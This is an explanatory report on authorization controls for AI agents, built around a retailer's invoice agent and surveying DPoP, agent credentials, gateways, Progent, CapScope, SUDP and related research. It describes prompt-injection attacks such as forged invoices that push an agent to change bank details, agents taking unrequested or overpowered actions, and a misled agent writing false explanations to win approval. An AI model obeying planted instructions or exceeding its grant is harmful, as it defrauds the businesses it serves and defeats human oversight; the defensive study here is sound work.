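Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9449, ties a token to its holder. The agent creates a cryptographic key pair and keeps the private key to itself. The authorization server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For every call, the agent uses its private key to sign a short statement containing the type and address of the request, the time and a unique identifier. The accounts system checks that the signature comes from the key whose fingerprint is in the token. A thief who copies the token from a log cannot produce the signature, and cannot reuse an old signed statement for any other request.

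The protection fails if the thief controls the agent's computer and can use the private key there. It also doesn't prevent confused deputy attacks. A dishonest supplier who hides an instruction in an invoice doesn't need to steal a token, because the agent that reads the instruction rightfully holds one and signs every call correctly.

### A credential that describes the agent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a service contacted by an AI agent to verify that it is dealing with an agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. The design keeps OAuth and OpenID Connect, the OpenID Foundation's standard for proving to one service that a user has logged in at another.

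They also add an agent credential and a delegation credential. The agent credential identifies a particular agent and describes its properties, including what it can't do. The delegation credential links the agent to its user and lists the agent's permissions and the circumstances in which they apply. A cryptographic signature ties the delegation to the user's digital identity, so an agent can't create its own delegation.

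The description of the agent lets other systems allow for its limits. In a hypothetical case from South and colleagues, a doctor uses an AI agent for diagnoses on a telemedicine portal, and the agent logs in with ordinary credentials. The patient's file includes a video assessment, but the agent can only read text, so it bases its diagnosis on the text. It adds a standard remark that it did not use all the available information, but the doctor overlooks the remark. If the credential had described the agent as text-only, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. Similarly, if invoice agent 7's credential showed that it could not read images, an accounts system could send photographed delivery notes to the operator's clerk.

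South and colleagues criticise the usual ways of restricting an agent as one-sided. A user can write limits into the prompt, or the company running the agent can block certain websites, but the service the agent uses receives no information about these limits and so cannot help enforce them.

They also want to translate plain-language limits into access rules. A finance manager might say "reconcile this year's invoices, but leave new suppliers to me", but an accounts system needs conditions it can evaluate. The translated rule might permit "match.write" only for invoices dated 2026 from suppliers whose records are at least 90 days old. The finance manager can then object that 90 days is too short. If the sentence had gone into the agent's prompt instead, the agent would have decided what "new" meant, perhaps differently for each invoice. The translation can still be wrong, particularly if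 a language model produces it, but the finance manager can correct it before the agent starts work.

### Where the standards stand

Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a US government request for information about securing AI agents. Many respondents, including Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation, called for agents to have unique, verifiable credentials with limited permissions that their owners can revoke at machine speed. Some of this support comes from companies that would supply the solution, such as Okta, which sells identity management.

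Standards bodies have moved more slowly. With token exchange, the finance manager may approve "the operator's software" without learning which agent will use her authority. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed two additions to close this gap. A field called "requested_actor" would identify the agent in the original request for consent, and an "actor_token" would let that agent authenticate itself when the software swaps the one-time code for an access token. The draft expired in February 2026, six months after its last revision, as IETF drafts automatically do unless someone renews them. The expiry was not a rejection, but the draft was an individual submission with no formal standing, so nobody should build on it as though it were a standard.

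The IETF's OAuth group held online meetings in September 2026 and scheduled more for October. Flanagan reports that the group is examining whether some of OAuth's assumptions still hold now that software agents act with less direct human involvement. On 14 September it discussed an alternative to DPoP that would use an existing standard for signing web requests. Flanagan cautions that the proposals differ in maturity and that discussing one does not mean accepting it.

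NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds demonstrations from commercial products, is still planning its contribution. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., February 2026) outlines a possible project based on existing standards such as OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE. It asks the public how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how to link an agent's identity to a human's, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that it drew more than 600 formal responses.

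The centre has since published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously. In November 2026, NCCoE's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence"), still described the project as potential and its draft description as a future step.

Even a finished demonstration might not cover the retailer's situation. Booth and colleagues concentrate on agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation can see and control them, and leave out external agents from untrusted sources for now. The operator's agent falls between these cases because it is external but works under a contract. According to South, OAuth has the same weakness, because it works well within a single trust domain (a set of systems under one authority) but may fall short between companies. NIST mentions newer work on carrying an agent's identity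 across several environments, and on Transaction Tokens, which are meant to narrow the authority as one program passes it to the next. It describes these standards as emerging or still evolving.

### What a valid token leaves open

Even with all of this working, the retailer's invoice agent 7 could mark INV-2044 as matched although the goods never arrived. The token would pass every check, and the retailer would pay the invoice. A commenter on NIST's post made the general point that an organisation can know every identity and have every authorisation valid, yet lose track of whether the agent is still doing what it was authorised to do.

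Supporters of agent identity can answer that no login system has ever checked the quality of a person's work either, and that identity still limits how far an error spreads and shows which agent to investigate. That defence is fair, but supporters who make it can no longer claim that identity alone keeps an agent to its task.

The "act" field also works only if the accounts system uses it. Tokens like the one above normally follow the JSON Web Token standard, under which services ignore any field they do not understand unless their own rules require otherwise. An accounts system that does not implement "act" will therefore accept the token, apply the scope and log only the finance manager's name. The retailer then ends up with impersonation even though the operator and the authorization server did everything correctly, and there is no refused request to alert anyone.

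Coarse scopes cause a similar problem. NIST concedes that moving to modern protocols does not automatically fix overly broad access. A token with Xero's old combined scope could identify invoice agent 7 precisely and still give it access to payments. Rich Authorization Requests don't solve this, because the agent can request only the types of action that the maker of the accounts system has defined.

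It is also unclear what an agent's identity should refer to. Booth and colleagues ask whether the information attached to it should be fixed or change with the task. If the operator replaces the language model behind invoice agent 7, the name in the token can stay the same even though the retailer tested the old model. The agent credential that South and colleagues propose could include the model version, but the retailer would have to trust the operator to keep it up to date.

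Some agents operate websites through a browser, clicking and typing as a person would, instead of using tokens. South observes that this bypasses the controls built into APIs.

### Meta's shopping agent and Amazon

On Sunday 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Meta's agent Muse from its website, after Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from the app. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the message that customers saw, which said that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon complained that Meta had never announced that Muse would visit the store, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, because they go into secure storage that the agent can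 use without reading.

Amazon's rules require agents to identify themselves by including a snippet of text in their web requests, as SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace* explains. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine likens this to asking people to state their name at an unmonitored door. Any program can send the same text, which doesn't show that a customer authorised anything. The article argues that companies fall back on terms of service because they have no adopted protocol for recognising each other's agents. Without one, each developer must build a separate arrangement for every shop.

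American law has not forced the two companies to settle the matter. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a similar shopping assistant, and a district court temporarily blocked the assistant in March 2026. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and sent the case back to the lower court. This ruling fits the view of software as an instrument, but it legally treats the user as the only visitor, while Amazon would like to distinguish the user from the assistant. Amazon has since filed an amended complaint, and Constantin notes that the complaint and the block on Muse both rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

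A token like the one for invoice agent 7 would meet some of Amazon's objections. It would name the customer as the subject and Muse as the actor, it could cover a single purchase, and Muse would not need the customer's password. But Amazon has commercial reasons to object even to a well-identified agent. Herrera (2026) reports in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that the companies were still negotiating in late November, mainly over search results and advertising. Amazon earns $68.6 billion from advertising, and an agent that goes straight to a product could bypass the adverts. Better identification might even hurt Meta in the short run, since Amazon can more easily block an agent that identifies itself.

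Meta makes separate arrangements with individual retailers, which build software connections for Muse. Reuters tried the agent in November with a $200 gift budget. The resulting article, *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), describes how Muse failed three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set from Ulta, one of these partners, and bought one from Sephora instead. Ulta said its automated security had blocked some of the requests, but Meta disputed this.

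The retailer in the invoice example is in a better position than Amazon's customers. It has a contract with the operator, both companies want the invoices reconciled, and they can agree which agent identities the retailer's server will accept. But they can't make the accounts software read the "act" field or offer narrower scopes. If its maker won't add these features, they need to put their own program in front of the software to inspect each call before letting it through.

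## The case for checking every action outside the agent

A gateway is a program that receives every call the agent tries to make and either passes it on or refuses it. Supporters consider it the only dependable limit on an agent that plans as it goes, because it checks each call before anything happens, which neither the contract nor the token does. The contract makes the operator pay afterwards, and a token with a broad scope lets a misled agent change a supplier's bank details.

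The check has to sit outside the language model. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that a rule such as "always ask before deleting" is only text in a prompt, which the model can fail to follow and other text can override. Developers also train models to resist planted instructions (indirect prompt injection), or add a second model to detect them. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) observes that these defences still rely on guessing whether a piece of text is an instruction. A gateway refuses a change of bank details without having to make that guess, whether the cause is a forged invoice, a misunderstanding or a fault in the model.

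Software can apply some of the controls that restrain employees, such as requiring a second approval. But Shajari (2026) explains in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that software has no equivalent of the employee who is allowed to do something but decides against it.

Experts support at least the aim. In 2026, researchers, developers and government safety institutes from 13 countries put least privilege first among ten principles for managing AI agents. They added that no single company in the chain can make agents secure. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 16 production systems that already have a basic version of this control, which lets a person set which tools, files or networks an agent can use. Codex, for example, starts with network access switched off.

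### One call, from proposal to result

Suppose the retailer runs a gateway on its own server, and invoice agent 7 has just compared INV-2044 with the order and the delivery record. The agent cannot change the accounts itself. Its model can only produce a proposal, which consists of the name of a tool and some arguments:

```
tool:       match.write
arguments:  invoice = "INV-2044", result = "matched", amount = 4200
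```

The software that runs the model, called the harness, sends this proposal to the gateway, which compares it with a policy. Leaving out the other read operations, the policy might look like this:

```
allow   invoice.read
allow   match.write       when  result in ["matched", "disputed"]
forbid  match.write       when  amount > 10000    then  ask the finance manager
forbid  supplier.update                           then  refuse and give the reason
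```

The gateway checks the "forbid" rules first. Neither applies to an invoice for €4,200, so it checks the "allow" rules, and the second one fits. If no rule had fitted, the gateway would have refused the call. It passes the call to a credential broker, a service that holds the real key to the accounts system. The broker adds the key, makes the call and returns the result, without the key, to the agent. The gateway records the proposal, the rule it applied and the outcome.

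If the next invoice contains a request to change the supplier's bank details and the agent follows it, the agent will propose "supplier.update". The gateway refuses the proposal, the broker never receives it, and the agent can continue with the following invoice. The gateway would refuse even without the last rule, since no "allow" rule covers that operation. The last rule keeps the operation blocked if a colleague later adds a careless "allow" rule, because "forbid" rules take precedence.

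The third rule is weaker than it looks, because the amount in the proposal comes from the agent. If the agent misreads €18,400 as €1,840, the finance manager will never see the invoice. The gateway should therefore look up the amount in the accounts system.

### Rules on tools and their arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses policies much like the one above. Few companies could write a new policy by hand for every task, so in Progent a language model drafts each one from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more.

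The revisions are risky because by then the drafting model's input includes text that an attacker may have written. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* permits, a new policy *P′* with *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)* adds no permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other revision is an expansion and needs approval. The comparison is made by a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions implies another, so the drafting model cannot add a permission without approval even if an attacker's text has altered its output. In the invoice job, Progent would automatically apply a revision that restricts "order.read" to the one order named on the invoice, but it would require approval for one that adds permission to read credit notes.

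Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles banking, travel, office work and Slack messages while some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many of its assigned tasks either way. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

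In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the policies instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the revisions were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to read. The first draft of the policy, without revisions, reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from setting permissions before the agent had read anything suspicious.

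The figures slightly overstate Progent's effectiveness, because Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that persuade a travel agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel. These attacks use only permitted calls, so no rule of this kind could stop them. Progent also has fewer attacks to prevent when the model itself resists them. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without any defence and 0.5% succeeded with Progent.

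### A ceiling for the task and less for each agent

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, which limits the permissions of agents that write software. Before the agent opens any files, a separate model call predicts which files and commands the task will need, using only the developer's request and the names of the project's files. The harness makes this prediction the upper limit on the agent's permissions and keeps it fixed for the whole task.

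Under that ceiling, every agent has its own set of capabilities. Bouras and colleagues define a capability as a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is a type of effect (reading, writing or running a command) and *φ* is a condition on a call's arguments. A call goes ahead only if the agent making it holds a capability with the right effect and the arguments satisfy *φ*. The harness keeps the capabilities in a table that the model can neither read nor change.

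Separate sets of permissions matter when several agents share a job. In the experiment, a coordinating agent delegated work to a runner, which ran the tests, a patcher, which changed the source code, and a verifier, which ran the tests again. A planted instruction in the test output would reach the runner. A single policy for the whole job has to permit changes to the source code so that the patcher can make repairs, which means the runner can change the code too. CapScope permits only the patcher to change it. Similarly, the retailer could have one agent read the invoices and another enter the results, so that a line planted in an invoice would reach an agent that cannot enter anything.

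The experiment covered five small repairs to Python code. Bouras and colleagues hid an instruction in one of five places, such as a project file or the test output, and ran each combination of repair and hiding place three times under each of four conditions. All 300 runs used the model Qwen3.5-Flash.

| Limits on the agents | Planted action took effect | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
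| None | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list made almost no difference because the planted instructions called for ordinary actions that nobody would think to forbid. With CapScope, the model still proposed the planted action in 34 of 75 runs, so the low attack success rate is due to the checks rather than to the model rejecting the instructions. All three successful attacks came through an instruction file that the harness loads automatically.

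CapScope more than doubled the average time, partly because misled agents often proposed the same forbidden action again after a refusal, and no person was there to stop them. Of the seven failed repairs, two failed because the ceiling left out a permission the patcher needed. The experiment, which used one model and five small tasks, shows that the mechanism works but provides little evidence about large projects, where the prediction is harder to get right.

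*Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a test closer to the retailer's case. A coordinating agent receives an invoice and tries to enter it in the register directly, although it is only allowed to pass the job to a specialist agent. The system refuses the call. The researchers scripted the agent's choices, so the test confirms that the system enforces the boundary but does not measure how often a real model would try to cross it.

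### A broker that needs the user's signature

Keeping the key away from the agent is worthwhile in itself. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) explain in *SUDP* that a planted instruction may mislead an agent for only a minute, but if the agent holds a reusable key then, the attacker may keep access to the account for much longer. They cite an audit of 17,022 published add-ons for AI agents that found credential leaks in 520.

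A broker that adds the key to any request it receives is a confused deputy, because the agent never sees the key but can still use it for anything the key permits. Yu and colleagues rated existing designs from their public documentation. The four secret managers and brokers they examined kept the key from the agent to varying degrees, but none required proof that the user had approved the particular operation. Agent identity schemes, including the one by South and colleagues, documented the user's authority but left the agent with a token it could reuse.

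SUDP, short for Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, combines the two protections. Suppose invoice INV-2051 is for €18,400, which is over the limit in the retailer's policy:

1. The agent proposes an operation: mark INV-2051 as matched, once, before 5 p.m. today.
2. The custodian, a broker that stores the key in encrypted form, issues a random number that it will accept only once.
3. The finance manager's phone shows her the operation. If she approves, the phone signs a fingerprint of the operation and the random number together.
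4. The phone sends the custodian the signature and a secret that it needs to decrypt the stored key.
5. The custodian calculates the fingerprint again from the operation it is about to carry out. If the signature fits, it decrypts the key, makes the call and returns only the result to the agent.

In the notation of Yu and colleagues, the phone signs *β* = H(*r* ‖ H(*o*)). I have left a fixed label out of the formula.

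Here *o* is the operation, *r* is the random number, H is a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If anyone swaps INV-2051 for another invoice after the approval, the fingerprint changes and the signature is no longer valid. Someone who copies the custodian's storage can't use the key, because the secret that decrypts it comes from the finance manager's device.

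She cannot approve 500 invoices one at a time, so SUDP also accepts a single signature for a list of operations, or a standing grant for recurring low-risk operations. A standing grant weakens the protection, since a misled agent can use it repeatedly within its scope. The retailer might accept that risk for small invoices and require a separate signature for each one above €10,000.

The main evidence for SUDP is a mathematical proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the protocol has six of the seven security properties Yu and colleagues define. The seventh, protecting the key while it is in the custodian's working memory, requires special hardware. The protocol adds less than a millisecond to each call, not counting the time the finance manager takes to decide. Unlike a benchmark, which covers only the attacks somebody tried, the proof covers every attack within its assumptions.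 But the proof assumes that the phone shows the finance manager exactly what she is signing, and it cannot prevent her from approving a bad match.

### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Suppose the retailer also lets the agent email suppliers about disputed invoices. The agent may read supplier records, which contain bank details and agreed prices, and send emails. If it reads one supplier's record and emails the contents to a competitor, a gateway that checks each call separately will approve both calls.

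Muruaga proposes making the decision depend on what has already happened in the session. An agent's scope has four parts, *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*). The first three are the resources, action types and data classes the agent may use. *X* is a list of pairs of actions that must not occur in the same session. If *X* contains the pair "read supplier record" and "send external email", the agent can do either one, but the system then refuses the other. Longer combinations work the same way. When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, the first three parts can only shrink and the list of forbidden pairs can only grow.

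Muruaga adds six session budgets, which limit the depth of delegation, the total possible damage, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of domains and the cost of computing. For the damage budget, the company gives each resource a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the retailer sets the budget at 1 and counts each read of a supplier record as 0.02. The agent can then open 50 records, enough for a batch of 30 invoices but not for copying every supplier's details. Whatever the agent has already used also counts against its sub-agents' budgets, so it cannot get a fresh budget by delegating.

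Muruaga tested the design on 3,154 cases from the AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent benchmarks. In one test, Muruaga inserted the harmful call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result did not depend on whether the model would fall for an attack. Data theft on AgentDojo then succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the system, depending on the domain, and in none with it. The system also blocked all 544 data thefts in InjecAgent.

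Attacks that need only one harmful action were harder to stop because there is no pair of actions to forbid. To catch them, the system compares each action with a description of the task that the user supplies at the start. This reduced the success rate of attacks that destroy data from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%. The agents' success at their proper tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other, a larger drop than with Progent.

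The guarantee holds only if somebody has listed every forbidden combination, the system decides on calls one at a time, and the attacker does not control the system itself. The list can also be too strict. Forbidding the pair above would stop the agent from reading a supplier's record and then emailing that supplier a question about its own invoice.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) uses broader labels instead of pairs. A session cannot combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. The labels remain even after the agent gives up the access that caused them, because it may still remember what it read. The invoice job needs all three, since suppliers write the invoices, the supplier records are sensitive, and entering a result changes the accounts. The agent could therefore compare the documents but not enter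 the result. A sub-agent would inherit the labels, so the retailer would need a person or a separately started task to enter it. The labels do not follow data into an unrelated agent's session, so a separate task would comply with the rule but might not remove the danger.

### Where the checks stop

A gateway checks only the actions that pass through it. Its policy does not apply if the operator's agent logs in to the accounts system through a browser or with an old password it finds in a configuration file. The retailer can prevent this by making the accounts system accept only the broker's key. If the operator runs the gateway, its staff can change the policy even if the agent cannot, so the retailer must again rely on the contract.

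The designers acknowledge similar gaps. Progent can run as a separate proxy, which is easy to install but misses tools built into the agent, or as part of the agent's own software, which covers those tools but requires code changes. CapScope checks which command an agent runs, but a permitted test command also runs whatever code the project contains. Bouras and colleagues therefore also recommend a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what any program inside it can reach. Zheng, Zhang and Mao enforce short-lived permissions both on tool calls and in the operating system (*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, 2026). Lower-level checks cover more, but as Zhou and Zhang note, their precision depends on how well somebody has translated the policy into the requests and objects at that level. For example, a rule that limits an agent to disputed invoices is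 simple to apply to a tool call but difficult to apply to network traffic.

A correct decision can also become outdated. Suppose the finance manager approves a match at 10:00, the call waits in a queue, and she withdraws the approval at 10:05 because a credit note has arrived. If the queue runs at 10:10 without another check, the accounts system records the match anyway. Shajari proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority and comparing the version used for approval with the current one at the last point before the action takes effect. An order approved under version 41 would fail once version 42 applied. Shajari tested this only with simulated financial trades, but the retailer could apply the principle by putting the final check in the broker.

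Some harmful actions stay within the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent checks tool calls but not the text an agent writes. A misled agent could send the finance manager a convincing but false explanation of why INV-2051 should be paid, and she might approve the payment. Shi and colleagues accept this limit and present Progent as one layer among several. Muruaga also does not claim to ensure that a permitted action is the right one.

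For the retailer, the most likely error of this kind is a false match. The gateway could catch many of these by comparing the invoice, the order and the delivery record itself before it allows a match. But ordinary software can check whether three numbers agree without an agent. The retailer pays for the agent to handle the invoices where they don't agree, and it has no simple rule for those that the gateway could apply.

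The published results don't show which design is best. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation and permission designs on the same benchmark. Progent and Bounded Agents both report results on AgentDojo, but their percentages measure different things. Shi and colleagues tested Progent by letting the model decide whether to follow the planted instruction, while Muruaga tested Bounded Agents by inserting the harmful call. The tests also concentrate on attacks, although agents sometimes take actions nobody requested even without an attacker. Rashidi cites a measured rate of up to 17.1% for such actions. A gateway should stop those that fall outside its policy, but the attack benchmarks don't measure how many do.

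Rashidi also found that every enforcement mechanism in the review assumes an honest policy author and doesn't address mistakes in the policy. Many lists of forbidden commands fail to block what their authors intended. Progent refuses anything the policy doesn't mention, which avoids the most common omission, but it can't correct a wrong belief about what a tool does. The retailer's policy forbids payments and allows "match.write". If the accounts system automatically pays every matched invoice at the end of the week, the agent can trigger a payment with a call that the policy permits. The gateway would work as designed, and only somebody who knew about the weekly payment run would notice the mistake.

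## Can the permissions a task needs be known in advance?

Schedule A of the contract, the token's scope and the gateway's policy all list the same five operations, which somebody has to choose before the agent starts. Least privilege seems to require this, since nobody can limit access to what a task needs without knowing what it needs. Such a list is easier to write for the invoice job, which repeats every month, because the retailer can learn from last month's steps. But companies also use agents for work whose steps they can't write out in advance, which is why Booth and colleagues asked the public for advice on least privilege.

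Many companies avoid the question. Enterprise agents typically receive a fixed set of credentials that covers every tool their role could require, according to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent is valuable because it can change how it carries out a task, and a developer who provides many tools at the start doesn't have to predict how it will do so.

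### Fifteen invoices that need a contract

Suppose some suppliers give the retailer a volume discount that appears on the invoice and in the supplier's contract but not on the purchase order. As a result, the prices don't match on 3% of invoices, or 15 of the 500 each month. The agent could resolve these mismatches by reading the contracts, but that is one of the 35 operations outside its grant.

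If the retailer adds the operation to the grant permanently, the agent can finish all 15 invoices without asking anyone. But it can also open any supplier's contract while it works on the other 485, and an attacker could exploit this by planting a line in one of those invoices. If the finance manager approves each reading separately, the agent has the access only when it needs it, but she has to answer 15 requests.

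The agent might also avoid the contract by looking for an earlier invoice on which the operator's clerk had already confirmed the same discount. This search requires no new permission. If the agent finds such an invoice for nine of the 15 cases, the clerk is left with six invoices.

| How the agent handles the discount | Invoices during which it has access it doesn't need | Requests to the finance manager | Invoices left for the clerk |
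|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent permission to read contracts | 485 | 0 | 0 |
| A request for each contract | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Earlier invoices only | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Earlier invoices first, then a request | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The columns measure different things, so the best row depends on what the contracts contain. If a request takes the finance manager two minutes, the last row takes 12 minutes of her time a month instead of 30, and the agent finishes everything. But if the contracts contain only delivery terms, 485 invoices' worth of unneeded access may do the retailer less harm than six interruptions. If they contain prices that a competitor would pay for, preventing unneeded access is worth even 30 minutes of her time.

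### Permissions belong to a plan

The goal "reconcile this invoice" does not by itself determine a smallest set of permissions, because an agent could achieve it by reading the contract or by searching earlier invoices, and each requires different access. Zhou and Zhang conclude that least privilege has to begin when the agent chooses its plan. Even a program that calculates the exact permissions for a plan can grant too much if a less intrusive plan would have worked.

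They express this as a search for a plan that needs only permissions the agent already has. Let Π be the set of plans that achieve the goal with sufficient quality, *A(π)* the permissions that a plan *π* requires, and *G* the permissions already granted. The agent should look for a *π* in Π with *A(π)* ⊆ *G*. If there is none, the agent can propose a specific addition to the grant, offer a more modest result or ask for clarification.

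In the example, *G* contains the five operations. The plan that uses earlier invoices needs only these, but the plan that reads the contract needs an operation outside *G*. Whether the invoice plan belongs in Π depends on the retailer's standard of quality. An earlier invoice shows that the clerk accepted the discount in March, but the contract may have changed in June. If the retailer requires proof that the discount still applies, the agent must read the contract and has to ask 15 times after all.

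Sometimes neither plan needs less access than the other. The agent could email the supplier about the discount instead of reading the contract. It would then not need access to the contract, but it would need permission to send messages, and the email would tell the supplier which invoice the retailer was querying. Zhou and Zhang suggest showing the person both plans, with the access each one requires. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) raises a related doubt about MiniScope, a program that calculates the smallest permissions for a plan, because its designers do not discuss whether there is only one best answer.

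Agents do not reliably choose the less intrusive route on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. The paper proposes that agents consider permissions while they plan, instead of encountering them only when an action is refused.

Training may also help. In a case study in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a main agent had to judge a reported boundary change from satellite images, survey measurements and legal documents, and it assigned each kind of evidence to a sub-agent. The trained model gave the sub-agents access to fewer tools and files than the untrained model did, and still completed the task. A single case cannot show how often permissions this narrow would leave out something the task needs.

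### Deriving the scope from the task

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from a finished plan. The agent submits the calls it intends to make, and a solver finds the cheapest set of OAuth scopes that covers them:

minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ, so that at least one chosen scope permits each call in the plan

Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if the solver chooses scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(*v*) is the number of operations the scope permits. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can permit more operations than choosing scopes for the whole plan at once. Suppose a plan reads one invoice and one order. The accounts system has an invoice scope with three operations, an order scope with three others, and a purchasing scope with four, including both reads. The two narrow scopes together permit six operations, whereas the purchasing scope covers the plan with four. Such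 overlaps are common in real software. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be reached by more than one route through the scopes.

To test the solver, Zhu and colleagues gave language models the same plans and lists of scopes and asked for the smallest set each plan needed. A language model had also written the users' requests, but the ten applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, were real. Three commercial models, including GPT-5, matched the solver's answer in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models in 20% to 34%. The commercial models mostly erred by granting too much, and rarely left out a permission the plan needed except in Outlook, where the scope names are misleading. On tasks across several applications, GPT-5's scopes permitted on average 1.12 times as many operations as the solver's, and those of Qwen 3, an open model, 2.19 times as many.

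The solver makes neither kind of error relative to the plan it receives, but the plan itself may be wrong. If a misled agent plans to download every supplier's contract, MiniScope finds the smallest scope that allows those downloads. It then prompts the user, who has to notice that the task doesn't require all of them.

Conseca, the system described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), sets permissions before there is a plan. A language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request and from information that the developer trusts, such as folder names. That model is never given emails or files that an outsider could have written, and ordinary code enforces the policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 invented office tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without any policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2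 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under a fixed policy that forbade every change.

Conseca prevented the agent from completing about two tasks in 20, hardly more than the loose fixed policy did. These failures occurred because the agent kept attempting steps that the task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it. But Conseca also stopped the agent from obeying a planted email that asked it to forward security reports, unless the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The loose policy let the agent forward them. Tsai and Bagdasarian call these results preliminary. Google now uses the design in a product for companies, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

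The Conseca paper also acknowledges that the system struggles when the right action depends on data it is not allowed to trust. This happens with the discounted invoices, because only the invoice itself shows that the agent will need a contract, and a supplier wrote the invoice. A policy writer that never reads invoices can permit access to all contracts or none, but it can't pick out the 15 the agent needs.

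A third method puts the decision in the authorization server. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025), the server receives the user's original request along with the permissions the agent requests. A language model on the server then judges whether the user's request calls for each tool. The Cisco researchers tested this on a public dataset called Toucan and on ASTRA, a dataset they built from 12 real tool servers, with tasks that needed one, two or three tools. Half of the agent's requests in the test were for tools the task did not need.

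| Tools the task needs | ASTRA: needed tools approved | ASTRA: approvals that were wrong | Toucan: needed tools approved | Toucan: approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 7% | 100% | 16% |
| 2 | 82% | 11% | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 57% | 19% | 86% | 20% |

An agent usually can't finish a task if it lacks even one of the tools it needs. If the server approves each needed tool with a probability of 0.57, independently of the others, it approves all three tools for a task only 0.57³ ≈ 19% of the time. El Helou and colleagues found a similar result when they combined the decisions for each task, with the rate of wrongly refused access reaching 78%. The invoice job needs five operations, more than any task in their test.

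The model did better on Toucan because its tasks often list the actions, while those in ASTRA only imply them. So the server can derive permissions fairly well when somebody has spelled out the steps, but in those cases a person could also have written the list of permissions. The judge in this test was GPT-4o, and a newer model might make fewer mistakes. A simpler matcher, which compared tool descriptions, shows the trade-off between approving tools wrongly and refusing them wrongly. On tasks with one tool, 99% of its approvals were right, but it refused 45% of the tools the agent needed.

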